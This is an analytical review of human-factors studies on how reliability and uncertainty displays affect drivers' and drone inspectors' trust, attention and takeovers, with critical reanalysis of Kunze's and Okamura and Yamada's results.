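Suppose a driver with no display watches the road half the time in all conditions, while a driver with a display watches it 30% of the time when the reading is good and 90% of the time when it is poor. If the reading is poor for one minute in ten, the second driver watches the road only 36% of the time overall, but is much more likely to be watching when the system is likely to fail. This driver would look careless if a study averaged attention over the whole drive, but vigilant if it measured attention in the last minute before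 a failure.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Kunze's drivers with the display also looked at the road slightly more in clear weather. The rest of the difference may come from how the drivers without a display behaved. Kunze's were so absorbed in the tablet that they looked at the road only a tenth of the time, so a display could hardly have reduced their attention to it. If Helldin's control drivers were watching the road closely, perhaps because they couldn't tell when the car would struggle, a display could free them to look away. The same display could therefore increase attention among drivers who neglect the road while reducing it among those who watch more than they need to.

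Takeover speed is harder to reconcile. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task kept both groups alert until the alarm came. That seems plausible, and the alarm probably also narrowed the gap, since a loud sound and a flashing screen prompt almost anyone to grab the wheel within a couple of seconds. The time to the first touch is therefore a poor measure of whether the driver knew what to do with the wheel, and the minimum time to collision is more useful here.

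Beller and colleagues found that drivers who were shown the car's uncertainty had a longer time to collision, were more aware of the situation, knew better that the system could fail, and trusted and accepted it more. Kunze and colleagues expected a humanlike display to raise trust in clear weather too, but it didn't. Their explanation is that people respond to humanlike features only when they are easy to recognise, and that a pulse is not as recognisable as a face.

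A simpler possibility is that drivers' trust depended on what happened after the display signaled uncertainty. Beller's drivers went through several failures, so they could learn that the worried face appeared when trouble was likely, and might reasonably have come to trust a car that warned them. Kunze's drivers rated their trust during a drive in which the car had handled every bank of fog so far, so they had seen the pulse rise without anything going wrong. Beller's symbol was also either on or off, which makes it closer to an alert than to a continuous reliability display, and its absence gave drivers an easy reason to relax.

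### Why average trust doesn't show calibration

Helldin and colleagues took their drivers' lower trust as a sign of better calibration, while Beller and colleagues counted higher trust among the benefits of their symbol. Both interpretations could be right, but a change in trust does not by itself show that trust is better calibrated.

Suppose the car copes with 80% of snowy stretches. Drivers who expect it to cope with 90% over-trust it by ten points. If a display lowers their expectation to 70%, they trust the car less, but their estimate is still off by ten points because they now under-trust it. Even if their expectations averaged exactly 80%, they might not adjust them to the conditions, like the pothole operator who expected 75% in all weather.

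Average trust also depends on how much bad weather the experimenter includes. Based on Kunze's trust ratings for the clearest road and for a visibility of 396 metres, drivers with the display would average 60% and drivers without it 78% if the two conditions were equally common. If only one stretch in ten were foggy, the averages would be 73% and 77%. A small study could easily miss this smaller difference, even though the display's effect at each visibility would be the same.

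Kunze's ratings are better evidence because they rise and fall with visibility. In Lee and See's terms, they show temporal specificity and some resolution. It is less certain that they show calibration, because nobody established how reliable the car was at each level of fog. It drove faultlessly through all of them until the one failure the experimenters had planned. For a visibility of 396 metres, 43% may have been about right or much too low. The display may also have influenced the percentages drivers gave, since it was showing them a number while the experimenter asked for one.

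### A display mixed with an alert

Whenever the simulated heartbeat sped up, the whole instrument screen turned red for half a second. Kunze and colleagues added the flash because a driver looking at a tablet might otherwise miss the change. The experiment therefore compared drivers who had both a continuous display and an alert with drivers who had neither, so the safer takeovers could have come from the heartbeat, the flash or the two together.

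Some of the results are hard to explain by the flash alone. Drivers looked at the display during the clear period, when the pulse stayed at its minimum. A flash signals only that uncertainty has risen, so drivers had to look at the pulse or the fog to learn that it had fallen again. Their trust at 77%, 63% and 43% suggests that they knew roughly where they were on the scale, though a driver prompted to look up could have judged the fog directly.

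The confusion matters most for the takeover result. A driver who looks up because of a red flash, sees thick fog and keeps watching the road would produce much the same result as one who follows the pulse throughout. If the flash produced that result, designers could drop the heartbeat and save drivers most of the checking.

To find out, an experimenter would need one group with the pulse and no flash, and another with the flash and no pulse. A third group would have neither but would be told at the start that fog makes the car less reliable. If that group watched the road in fog as closely as the others, the benefit would have come from knowing one fact about the sensors, and a live reading would have added nothing in this scenario. A live reading might still help when drivers can't see the cause of the uncertainty, such as a dirty sensor.

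### Lights, vibration and separate readings

In later experiments, Kunze tried to keep the benefit while reducing how much drivers had to check the display. Drivers have to look directly at a number to read it, so they can't follow it while looking at the road or a tablet. They can notice a light at the edge of their vision or a vibration in the seat without looking away.

*Evaluation of variables for the communication of uncertainties using peripheral awareness displays* (Kunze, 2018) compared changes in a light's brightness, colour, position, size, pulse frequency and speed of movement. People found all of them logical except position. Changes in pulse frequency interrupted people most, so pulse frequency is mainly suited to warnings.

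Kunze (2018), in *Preliminary evaluation of variables for communicating uncertainties*, found that a strengthening vibration, or long bursts with short breaks, conveyed rising uncertainty well, but advised against using vibration for falling uncertainty. In the detailed results, every vibration pattern suggested that the car was struggling more. A vibrating seat can therefore alert drivers, but it can't replace a continuous display that also has to show them when they may relax.

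In the finished design, a strip of light above the tablet grew and changed colour as uncertainty rose, and pulsed when the uncertainty became serious. The seat vibrated when uncertainty reached its highest level. After five design experts complained, Kunze left the strip dark when uncertainty was very low, so that drivers had one less thing to monitor. Because the strip could also be dark if it was broken, a separate small light showed that the display was working.

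Twenty-four new drivers then used both this design and the heartbeat, in balanced order, with one takeover on each drive. Kunze's results favour the lights and vibration on most measures. The gaze figures below come from periods of highest uncertainty:

| Measure | Heartbeat | Light and vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the display | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Gaze on the road | 31.8% | 45.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.50 s | 3.50 s |
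| Rated mental demand, out of 7 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Rated effort, out of 7 | 5.2 | 3.1 |

As uncertainty rose, trust fell by similar amounts with both displays, from 86% to 33% with the heartbeat and from 88% to 29% with the lights. Drivers paid less attention to the display and the tablet, and most of that attention seems to have gone to the road. Twenty of the 24 drivers preferred the new design. One said that with the number, "I had to look more often for changes".

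After uncertainty first rose from its lowest level, drivers took an average of 7.8 seconds to look at the road with the heartbeat display and 2.6 seconds with the lights. If the heartbeat screen still flashed red in this experiment, many drivers must have missed it. That would make it less likely that the flash fully explains the first study's results, but it also shows that a busy driver can miss a change in a reading that is in plain view.

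When uncertainty was lowest, drivers solved 30.9 tasks a minute with the lights and 29.9 with the heartbeat, a difference that was not significant. No one drove without a display, so the experiment can't show whether the 14% drop in work from the first study had disappeared or whether both designs still caused some of it. Drivers looked at the light strip most often at low to moderate uncertainty, when it first came on.

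The comparison has the same confound as the original study, but more strongly. The new design was easier to see from the corner of the eye and also had more forceful alerts, so the extra second before a collision might come from either change. This hardly matters to a carmaker, since the combination worked, but it leaves open whether drivers benefit from having the reading displayed all the time.

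Kunze also tried giving drivers more detail. An automated car may lose track of faded lane markings while still keeping a safe distance from the car in front, and a single overall reading hides the difference. People may also overlook such differences on their own. Kunze describes an experiment by Keller and Rice in which 36 people monitored two gauges, each with its own automated aid. When one aid was unreliable and the other perfect, people monitored the perfect aid's gauge no better than the unreliable aid's. In later experiments, stating each aid's reliability reduced this effect.

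Twenty drivers compared a single uncertainty symbol with separate symbols for steering and speed. Symbols turned red and shook to show uncertainty. The automation then failed without an alarm, four seconds from a collision, either at the start of a bend or behind another car on a straight road. The separate symbols did not significantly improve the minimum time to collision, how quickly drivers took over or how smoothly they manoeuvred. Ten drivers preferred the separate symbols, eight preferred the single symbol and two were undecided.

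Drivers who favoured the detail said they understood the system better, while others found it unnecessary or worried that they would take over only the function marked in red. There was little sign that drivers did this. With either display, 14 of the 20 both steered and used the pedals.

The study's design made it hard for the extra detail to show a benefit. The whole system shut down whichever function failed, so knowing which one was unreliable did not change what the driver had to take over. Kunze also told the drivers to monitor the car and gave them no tablet to look at. Their attention was already on the road, so neither display could increase it much.

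## Drivers who used an indicator of the car's limits over several weeks

Kunze's volunteers used each display for a drive or two, but the owner of an automated car would see one every day. Over time, the owner might learn from the display where the automation is weak and hardly need to look at it, or might stop noticing it.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, followed 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 for three weeks. The drivers came to a simulator once a week and completed six half-hour drives in all. Their partially automated car steered and kept its distance from the car ahead, but the driver had to watch the road throughout. Sharp bends, erased road markings, sudden traffic jams and thick fog could each cause the automation to suspend some or all of its control, and the driver then had to take over.

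The results come mainly from the first and last drives. Each drive contained five bends, five stretches of worn markings, five traffic jams and five patches of fog, and the automation handled four out of every five. Both groups had a basic display that showed which functions were on, and one group also had an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits. All the drivers had read a tutorial describing all four limits, so anything drivers learned from the indicator was in addition to that.

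### How the indicator anticipated a bend

In a bend, the automation's limit is a maximum sideways acceleration. A car travelling at speed v round a bend of radius r has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. The car measures its own speed and gets the radius from a digital map, so it can calculate in advance whether it will exceed the limit.

If the automation's limit is an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it would disengage in a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 90 km/h (25 metres per second), where the acceleration is 25²/200, or about 3.1. At 85 km/h the acceleration is about 2.8, so slowing down by 5 km/h would allow the automation to stay on. The indicator gave this kind of advice. A yellow cloud meant that the car was getting closer to a limit, and a larger red cloud meant that it would soon reach it. An icon and a short text gave the cause and told the driver what to do.

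The indicator measured the distance to a known boundary, whereas a confidence score estimates the chance of being right. It can therefore warn only about limits that the designers have identified. It also works best when the car can detect the problem early. Drivers had 20 seconds' warning of a bend and 8 seconds' warning of a traffic jam, but only 3 seconds' warning of fog or erased markings. A car at 90 km/h travels 75 metres in 3 seconds.

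### Better knowledge, much the same driving

The table shows averages of the first and last drives. Each cell lists the figure for drivers with the indicator, then the figure for drivers with the basic display. Bold type marks the statistically significant differences.

| Situation | Gaze on the instruments before a suspension | Knowing that the automation has a limit there, out of 10 | Driving after the suspension |
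|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | **46% / 9%** | **6.2 / 4.3** | 0.88 m / 0.73 m from lane centre |
| Erased markings | **13% / 5%** | 7.9 / 8.0 | 1.25 m / 1.25 m from lane centre |
| Traffic jam | 31% / 31% | **3.6 / 2.0** | 2.4 s / 2.2 s behind the car ahead |
| Fog | 7% / 7% | 7.2 / 6.7 | **0.30 m / 0.43 m from lane centre** |

(For bends, the paper's text gives the gaze figures as 10% and 2%, which is a similar ratio.)

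The gain in knowledge was modest. Drivers rated 12 statements about the automation, and those with the indicator did significantly better on two. If the indicator had no effect and the statements were independent, at least two significant differences would occur about one time in eight, and at least two favouring the indicator only about one time in thirty. The traffic-jam score is also worrying because, even with the indicator, drivers tended to believe falsely that the car could brake for any slower vehicle.

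The advantage was already present after the first drive and did not grow significantly. Both groups learned more about some of the limits with practice, at a similar rate. The indicator seems to have helped drivers learn early on, while later learning in both groups seems to have come from experience.

Better knowledge did not lead to better driving. Driving improved only in fog, where drivers with the indicator did not look at the instruments more or know more about the limit. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that icons and text improve knowledge but require a direct look, whereas drivers can see the cloud's colour and size in their peripheral vision and use them to steer. That would explain the improvement in fog, but the same cloud also appeared before bends, where it did not help.

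The indicator was also just one part of the richer interface. When the automation stopped steering, the car played two falling notes, or three if it also stopped controlling speed. The steering wheel was stiffer while the automation was on and jerked when the automation was suspended. Any of these signals could have helped drivers in fog, and because the same group had all of them, there is no way to tell how much the indicator contributed.

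Several things may explain why knowing about a limit did not help drivers deal with it. Steering a car that has suddenly stopped steering itself is a skill, and both groups got better at it. On roads with erased markings, for instance, their average distance from the lane centre fell from 1.42 to 1.07 metres between the first and last drives. The experiment also measured driving only after a suspension, so the results did not include suspensions that drivers avoided by slowing down. Drivers were instructed to travel at the maximum legal speed, which discouraged them from slowing down even when the indicator might have advised it.

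Reading the display may also have distracted drivers from the road. Monsaingeon and colleagues treat the extra gaze on the instruments as a sign of appropriate attention, but this is doubtful in a sharp bend, where the driver needs to see the road. Kunze's work on the heartbeat display had already shown how much a visual display can draw a driver's gaze. On the first drive, drivers with the indicator strayed an average of 1.12 metres from the lane centre after a suspension in a bend, compared with 0.81 metres for drivers without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the extra looking helped.

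### Do people stop noticing a permanent display?

Over the three weeks, drivers showed little sign of ignoring the indicator. Before a suspension in a bend, the share of gaze on the instruments rose from 42% on the first drive to 50% on the last. Before erased markings, it fell from 15% to 10%, but the change was not significant.

Drivers with the richer interface also had a higher workload, averaging 21.6 on a scale with a maximum of 60, compared with 16.2 for the other drivers. Workload fell with practice in both groups, but the gap did not narrow significantly. It probably would have narrowed if drivers had stopped attending to the interface.

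But these drivers met a possible problem every 90 seconds, which gave them a reason to watch the indicator. Kunze and colleagues cite a less encouraging study, *Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2017), as evidence that people who monitor an uncertainty display for a long time miss changes in it. In that study, six people made the same half-hour motorway trip in a self-driving car on five consecutive weekdays. They brought whatever they would want on a commute, such as something to read or films to watch.

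A "health-bar" on a tablet in the centre console showed the state of the automation. Green meant no problems, amber meant a minor problem that needed no action, and red meant the driver might have to intervene. On the first three days, the bar changed randomly between green and amber. On the fourth day, thick fog came down, the bar dropped to red, and an alarm sounded. The drivers then had five seconds to take control.

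Two of the six drivers, one reading and the other watching a film, missed the falling bar and didn't realize anything was wrong until the alarm sounded. Others used the bar's warning to prepare. One put both hands on the wheel, and another moved a laptop from lap to passenger seat and kept watching a film, ready to take over.

This is weak evidence that long use makes people miss changes. Two of six drivers missed the bar, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Nobody faced the same emergency on the first day, so those two might have missed the bar then as well. One participant reported checking it while reading email but hardly noticing it during videos, so the activity could explain the misses as much as the number of days could.

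The drivers also had good reason to ignore the bar. For three days its changes had been of no consequence, and the amber level explicitly required no action. Monsaingeon's indicator, by contrast, warned of suspensions that then happened. People may keep watching a display only as long as its changes help them prepare for something. If so, drivers could learn from a display that varies constantly within a safe range to overlook the one change that matters. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including whether the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

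### Rising trust and what it means

In Monsaingeon's study, trust rose more among drivers with the richer interface. Their median rating rose by one point on a ten-point scale between the first and last drives, while the median change in the other group was zero. Monsaingeon and colleagues link this to better knowledge of the automation and suggest that more information about how it works reassures drivers.

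As in the snow and fog experiments, a change in overall trust doesn't show whether calibration improved. The automation coped with 16 of the 20 situations in both the first week and the third. It would have been more useful to ask drivers how likely the car was to cope with the next bend or patch of fog, because the researchers knew the answer.

*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger rise in trust. Fifty people in the United States watched videos of city drives, one each morning and one each evening for three days. Image-recognition software had coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red and traffic signs yellow, and an icon above each pedestrian predicted whether that person would cross. Viewers saw the uncertainty as flickering icons and wrongly coloured objects, not on a gauge.

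On a five-point scale, trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to +3, rose from 0.94 to 1.60. Mental workload did not change significantly.

The ratings could have risen because the participants were getting used to the rides. Every video ended without an accident, and the software had no part in the driving, so its mistakes had no consequences. No group watched the same videos without the colours and icons. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so an easier street on the third day could have raised the ratings too.

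One result even suggests that calibration got worse. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation. They were sceptical at first, but their agreement rose. The statement was false, and some participants had noticed errors. One wrote that "a statue was indicated as a person", and another that the car had missed several people at a bus stop. The rise in agreement is hard to reconcile with Jansen and colleagues' argument that the visualisations bring expectations into line with what the car can do.

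When the system gets worse, trust that comes from familiarity should keep rising, or at least hold steady, while well-calibrated trust should fall. Jansen and colleagues used the same software throughout, so they could not test this. Kunze's drivers trusted the system less as the fog thickened, but only within a single session.

### Learning from experience alone

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) helps in judging what a display adds, because it examines how well people estimate reliability without one. It reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The adviser's reliability changed at certain points without warning, and the students'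 estimates moved towards the new level but lagged behind it.

The students did average over past performance, but they gave recent results more weight. A simple rule of this kind is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how quickly the person learns. The version that fitted best overall has two such estimates running side by side, one slow and one fast. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart.

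In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the switch came when the two estimates were 30 points apart. With these figures, an operator of the pothole software would change expectations sharply after a single answer. If the operator believes the software is 95% reliable and then sees it make a mistake, the slow estimate falls to 92% and the fast one to 62%. The gap is just large enough to trigger the switch, so the operator now expects 62%. After one correct answer, the fast estimate rises to 75%, the gap narrows to 17 points, and the operator expects 92% again.

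If fog cuts the software's reliability from 95% to 55%, the slow estimate needs about 23 pictures, on average, to fall halfway to the new level. The fast estimate falls sooner but overreacts to isolated mistakes. An accurate gauge would drop when the fog arrived and would not move just because the software got one picture wrong.

The students varied considerably, and some hardly seemed to learn. But a model that weighted all past results equally fitted very few of them. The students also found out the right answer every time, an advantage drivers rarely have.

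Trust can be slower to recover than these estimates would suggest. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had people identify the dominant colour in an image with automated advice, over 300 trials. Trust fell when the advice went from 100% to 50% reliable, but it also fell when the advice improved from 50% to 100%. It rose only in a group whose advice started at 70% and improved. A running average of recent results should eventually have risen in both groups whose advice improved, so the people who started at 50% may have stopped updating their opinion, or their trust may have depended on more than how likely they thought the advice was to be right.

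Behaviour can lag behind accuracy in the same way. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) asked 89 people to estimate the mix of two colours, then showed them a machine's recommendation and let them revise their answer. (The title refers to averaging the person's own estimate with the machine's.) People moved 57% of the way towards the recommendations while these were accurate, 32% when they became poor, and only 46% when they were accurate again.

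This lingering caution made their final answers less accurate. The answers were off by an average of 1.79 percentage points after the machine recovered, compared with 1.58 before it got worse, even though the participants' unaided estimates had improved. Copying the machine would have cut the error to 0.75 points in both periods. A display could be particularly useful at such a moment, since a user who has stopped relying on a system needs a reason to start again.

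Drivers in a simulator recovered their trust much faster. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) gave 40 people a self-driving car that had a tablet for watching videos but no reliability display. Their trust averaged 5.72 out of 7 on a sunny drive and 3.77 on a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and the risk of losing half their pay. They took control 3.3 times on the riskier drive, compared with 1.3 times on the sunny one, and spent less time looking at the videos.

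These drivers responded to danger without any display, whereas Kunze's drivers without one carried on much as before in thick fog. This is most likely because a swerve, unlike fog alone, shows that the automation is working poorly, though the money may also have contributed. A reliability display should help most when the car still drives smoothly but its sensors are getting worse.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third, whether the failures came early or late in the drive. Among drivers who had them early, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully in the remaining 11 minutes or so. They also watched the road more during the failures and went back to their videos soon afterwards.

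Ebinger and colleagues see the recovery in trust as a sign that drivers recalibrate, and they are more concerned that people lose the benefits of automation while their trust is low. The speed of the recovery could also be a concern, because nobody had told these drivers why the car swerved or whether the fault had gone, and a few minutes of smooth driving is weak evidence that it had. A live reliability reading could have given them a better reason to relax or, if the reading stayed low, to keep watching the road.

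## Drone inspectors who kept relying on a failing system

Ebinger's drivers had no reliability display but could tell from the car's swerves that the automation was working poorly. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, people could see a reliability display the whole time. The displayed reliability dropped sharply when the weather turned bad, but people who got no other warning kept leaving most of the work to the drone. People have used this result to argue for replacing continuous displays with occasional warnings, so the strength of the evidence matters.

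Participants steered a simulated drone and inspected a road for potholes at a series of checkpoints. About three in ten checkpoints had a pothole. At each one, participants chose "Auto" or "Manual". If they chose "Auto", the software gave its verdict and showed the picture of the road for three seconds. If they chose "Manual", they looked at the picture and gave their own answer. An indicator in the bottom left corner of the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection currently was.

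Okamura and Yamada told participants beforehand that people get an average of 75% of manual inspections right. They also said that the automatic inspection was very reliable, but that this could change with the weather and sunlight. Participants completed three practice checkpoints, then six in good weather, where the software was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the pictures became dark and foggy, and the software's reliability fell to 50%, so participants would do better by inspecting the road themselves.

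### Defining over-trust by what people choose

Okamura and Yamada start from three probabilities. P_auto is the software's chance of getting a task right, P_man is the user's chance of getting it right by hand, and P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto. In the simplest definition, a user over-trusts the software when P_trust is higher than P_auto and under-trusts it when P_trust is lower.

Because measuring P_trust would mean interrupting the user, they replaced these definitions with a pair that depends partly on what the user does. Write P̂_man for the user's own estimate of P_man, which is a measure of self-confidence. Then:

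- Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man, and P_man > P_auto.
- Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man, and P_man < P_auto.

The first inequality in each line concerns what the user believes, and the second concerns what is true. Okamura and Yamada infer the belief from the user's choice of button, assuming that someone who presses "Auto" expects the software to do better. They could determine the second inequality because they had set P_auto themselves and had designed the pictures so that people would get more than 75% right. Participants actually got 81% of their manual inspections right in good weather and 86% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance.

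The new definitions can classify a participant differently from the old ones. Suppose the software is right 50% of the time during the storm. One participant thinks it is right 65% of the time but expects to get 75% right by hand. This person overestimates the software by 15 points but presses "Manual", and so doesn't count as over-trusting it. Another reads the indicator correctly but expects to get only 45% right by hand. This person presses "Auto" and counts as over-trusting the software, despite having misjudged only their own accuracy. A third might know that manual inspection is more accurate but press "Auto" because it is quicker, and would also count as over-trusting the software.

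Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish appraisal errors, where people misjudge how useful the automated or manual option is, from action errors, where people knowingly choose the option with the worse expected outcome. A record of button presses does not show which error a person made.

How much people trust a system can also differ from how much they use it, as it did in the robot and combat experiments. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that had measured both and concluded that the correlation was too weak to use either as a measure of the other. The drone results are therefore safer to treat as results about reliance, which still matter because a missed pothole is equally bad whether or not the inspector trusted the system.

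### The detection rule and the four cues

A participant might choose "Auto" once in a storm by mistake or to test it, so Okamura and Yamada looked at three checkpoints at a time. The software flagged a checkpoint if the participant chose "Auto" when P_man was greater than P_auto. It gave a trust calibration cue if it had flagged the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

In the storm, a participant who chose auto, manual, auto would therefore get a cue at the third checkpoint. The rule still allows some reliance, since a participant could use the automatic inspection at every third checkpoint (auto, manual, manual, auto) and never see a cue.

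The cue came just after the participant pressed "Auto", so it presumably had its effect on later choices. There were four versions, and each participant who got cues saw or heard only one of them:

- a red warning sign in the shape of an upside-down triangle
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz
- a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea"
- an animated drone with an unhappy cartoon face

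The tone played once, and the other cues stayed near the "Auto" button for two seconds. None gave a figure for the software's reliability. Okamura (2020) explains in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, that the cues were meant as notifications, not as information about the system. A fifth group got no cues, but all five groups had the reliability indicator.

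### What people did in the storm

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online and analysed 116, excluding the 78 who flew the drone too far from the checkpoints and ran out of time. The analysis compares the six checkpoints in good weather with checkpoints 10 to 15, which were in the storm. The last column of the table gives a rough prediction, explained below.

| Group | People | Manual, good weather | Manual, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm | Predicted accuracy |
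|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% | 58% |
| Warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% | 63% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% | 65% |
| Verbal cue | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% | 73% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% | 63% |

Without a cue, the share of checkpoints people inspected by hand rose from 15% to 22%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. With the verbal cue, it rose from 17% to 63%.

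The measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the sensitivity of signal detection theory, here meaning how well the person and the software together told roads with potholes from roads without. It is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A team that finds 80% of the potholes and wrongly reports one on 20% of the clear roads has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. A team that reports potholes equally often whether or not there is one has a d′ of zero.

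The d′ scores are a useful check on accuracy, because a person could get about 70% of the checkpoints right without finding any potholes, just by answering "no pothole" every time. That would beat the no-cue group's 60% and nearly match the verbal group's 72%. The verbal group's d′ of 0.92 was significantly higher than the no-cue group's 0.38, so its better accuracy didn't come just from saying "no" more often. Individual d′ scores are crude, however, because six checkpoints contain about two potholes on average, and a person who faces two can find only none, one or both.

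Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the published test averaged over both periods, and the cues could make a difference only in the storm, so the test was likely to miss an effect. In the storm alone, the 12-point gap between the verbal and no-cue groups is about twice its standard error. That would be suggestive for a single planned comparison, but five groups allow ten comparisons, which makes a gap this large more likely to appear by chance.

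There is a better reason to believe in the gap, which is that the manual rates predict it. If m is the share of checkpoints that people inspect by hand, and they get 86% of those right while the software gets 50% of the rest right, overall accuracy should be

0.86m + 0.50(1 − m).

For the verbal group this gives 0.86 × 0.63 + 0.50 × 0.37, or about 73%. For the no-cue group it gives 58%. The predictions for all five groups are within about two points of the observed figures. Extra manual work is therefore enough to explain the extra accuracy, and the cue need not have made people more careful or better at spotting potholes. Even the verbal group left more than a third of the checkpoints to a system that was right only half the time. If everyone had switched completely to manual inspection, accuracy would have been 86%.

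The formula assumes that people who kept pressing "Auto" would have done as well by hand as those who pressed "Manual". That may not be true, since people who doubt their eyesight may have good reason to. For a later experiment with the same task, Okamura and Yamada had 32 other people do every inspection by hand. These people averaged 79% in bad weather, which is lower than 86% but still far better than the software.

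The evidence for the other three cues is weaker than summaries of the study suggest. The manual rate rose significantly in each of those groups when the storm came, but not in the no-cue group. However, none of the three had a significantly higher manual rate than the no-cue group during the storm, and that is the comparison that matters. Slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, nevertheless report that any kind of cue improved trust calibration over no cue, and recommend showing cues only when trust needs calibrating "rather than continuously". *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* lists the study as showing that cues improved trust and team performance. The study had no trust ratings, and performance clearly improved only with the verbal cue and only in d′.

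### What happened before the cues

The published analysis leaves out checkpoints 7 to 9, the first three in the storm. Okamura and Yamada write that no cues appeared there because the detection rule needed data from three checkpoints. These checkpoints are interesting because all 116 people had only the storm and the indicator to guide them.

According to the paper's totals, participants chose "Manual" 504 times out of 1,740 over the first 15 checkpoints. The group averages imply that about 116 of these choices were in good weather and about 284 were at checkpoints 10 to 15. That leaves about 104 manual choices out of 348 at checkpoints 7 to 9, or 30%. Rounding in the published averages could move that figure by two percentage points in either direction.

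The manual rate rose from 17% in good weather to about 30% as soon as the storm began. With 116 people, that rise is probably too large to be chance. People responded to the storm, the indicator or both before any cue prompted them to, though most still pressed "Auto".

This makes the no-cue group's 22% at the later checkpoints harder to interpret. Perhaps that group responded less than the others from the start, in which case some of the gap between it and the verbal group existed before the cues appeared, and the cues can't have caused that part. Or perhaps its members tried manual inspection when the storm began, found it slow and gradually went back to relying on the system. If so, they had understood that something was wrong but didn't keep up the effort of inspecting manually.

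Some of the cue figures suggest that the groups already differed. The paper's text rules out cues before the tenth checkpoint, but one of its tables gives cue rates for the ninth. At that checkpoint, 78% of the warning-sign group met the rule for a cue, compared with 48% of the verbal group. If these were the first cues, more than half of the verbal group had already inspected either the ninth checkpoint by hand or both the seventh and eighth. However, the printed rule, read literally, would allow a cue at the eighth checkpoint, which could have influenced choices at the ninth. Okamura and Yamada have published their complete data, so anyone could settle whether the groups already differed by comparing them at checkpoints 7 and 8.

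The verbal cue probably still had an effect. In that group, the number of people who met the rule for a cue fell from 14 of 29 at the ninth checkpoint to two at the fifteenth. In the cartoon group, it rose from 10 to 12 of 19. But the jump from 17% to 63% may overstate the verbal cue's effect.

### The indicator's own effect

Okamura and Yamada conclude that continuously presenting the reliability information did not help people overcome their bias towards the automation. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had the indicator. Without it, the no-cue group's manual rate in the storm might have been the same 22%, which would mean the indicator had no effect, or it might have been 10%, which would mean the indicator more than doubled the rate.

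The 7-point rise in the no-cue group was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test, is roughly −6 to +20 points. The data are compatible with no response, but also with a response about as large as the one that followed the falling tone.

The storm darkened the screen and came with thunder, and people already knew that weather could affect the software. As with the fog in Kunze's study, the reliability display changed along with something people could already see, so a finding that it made no difference here would be weak evidence about its effect when faults are hidden.

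The experiment does show that an on-screen reliability reading doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. People whose indicator had dropped to 50% still chose the automatic option at 78% of the checkpoints, even though they had been told that manual inspection was right 75% of the time. Designers therefore can't count on a gauge alone to stop people from relying on a failing system, whatever those people would have done without one.

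### Why the falling reading had so little effect

Okamura and Yamada explain the result with a model by Mirnig and colleagues in which users move through four stages: perception, understanding, prediction and adaptation. They suggest that people without cues saw the indicator fall but may not have learned enough to get beyond perception. A cue that came right after a choice was easier to connect with it. They also think people would have behaved differently if the experiment had given them enough time to learn how the indicator related to the software's performance.

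This is plausible, but even the first stage is an assumption. Nobody tracked the participants' eyes or asked what the indicator had read. Steering the drone was evidently difficult, since 40% of the people recruited lost their way and dropped out of the analysis. Those who remained may have been so busy steering that they rarely looked at the corner of the screen. (The dropouts themselves are unlikely to explain the main result. The no-cue and verbal groups ended up almost the same size, with 28 and 29 people. But the findings apply only to people who could manage the steering, and the others might have used the indicator even less.)

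People may also have read the indicator and not believed it. They had only six checkpoints in the main task to learn how far to trust a high reading. In Strickland and colleagues' ship-classification task, people made 40 decisions before the automation's reliability first changed, and learned the right answer each time. Okamura and Yamada reasonably gave the drone inspectors no such feedback, because a real drone wouldn't have the right answer either. But without it, people could catch the software's mistakes only by studying the picture in the three seconds it was on screen, which was most of the work of a manual inspection.

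The lack of feedback could matter a lot. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, average trust ratings hardly changed, whether the automation was getting better or worse. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a similar experiment in which people see the true answer after every trial, so they can judge both the automation and themselves.

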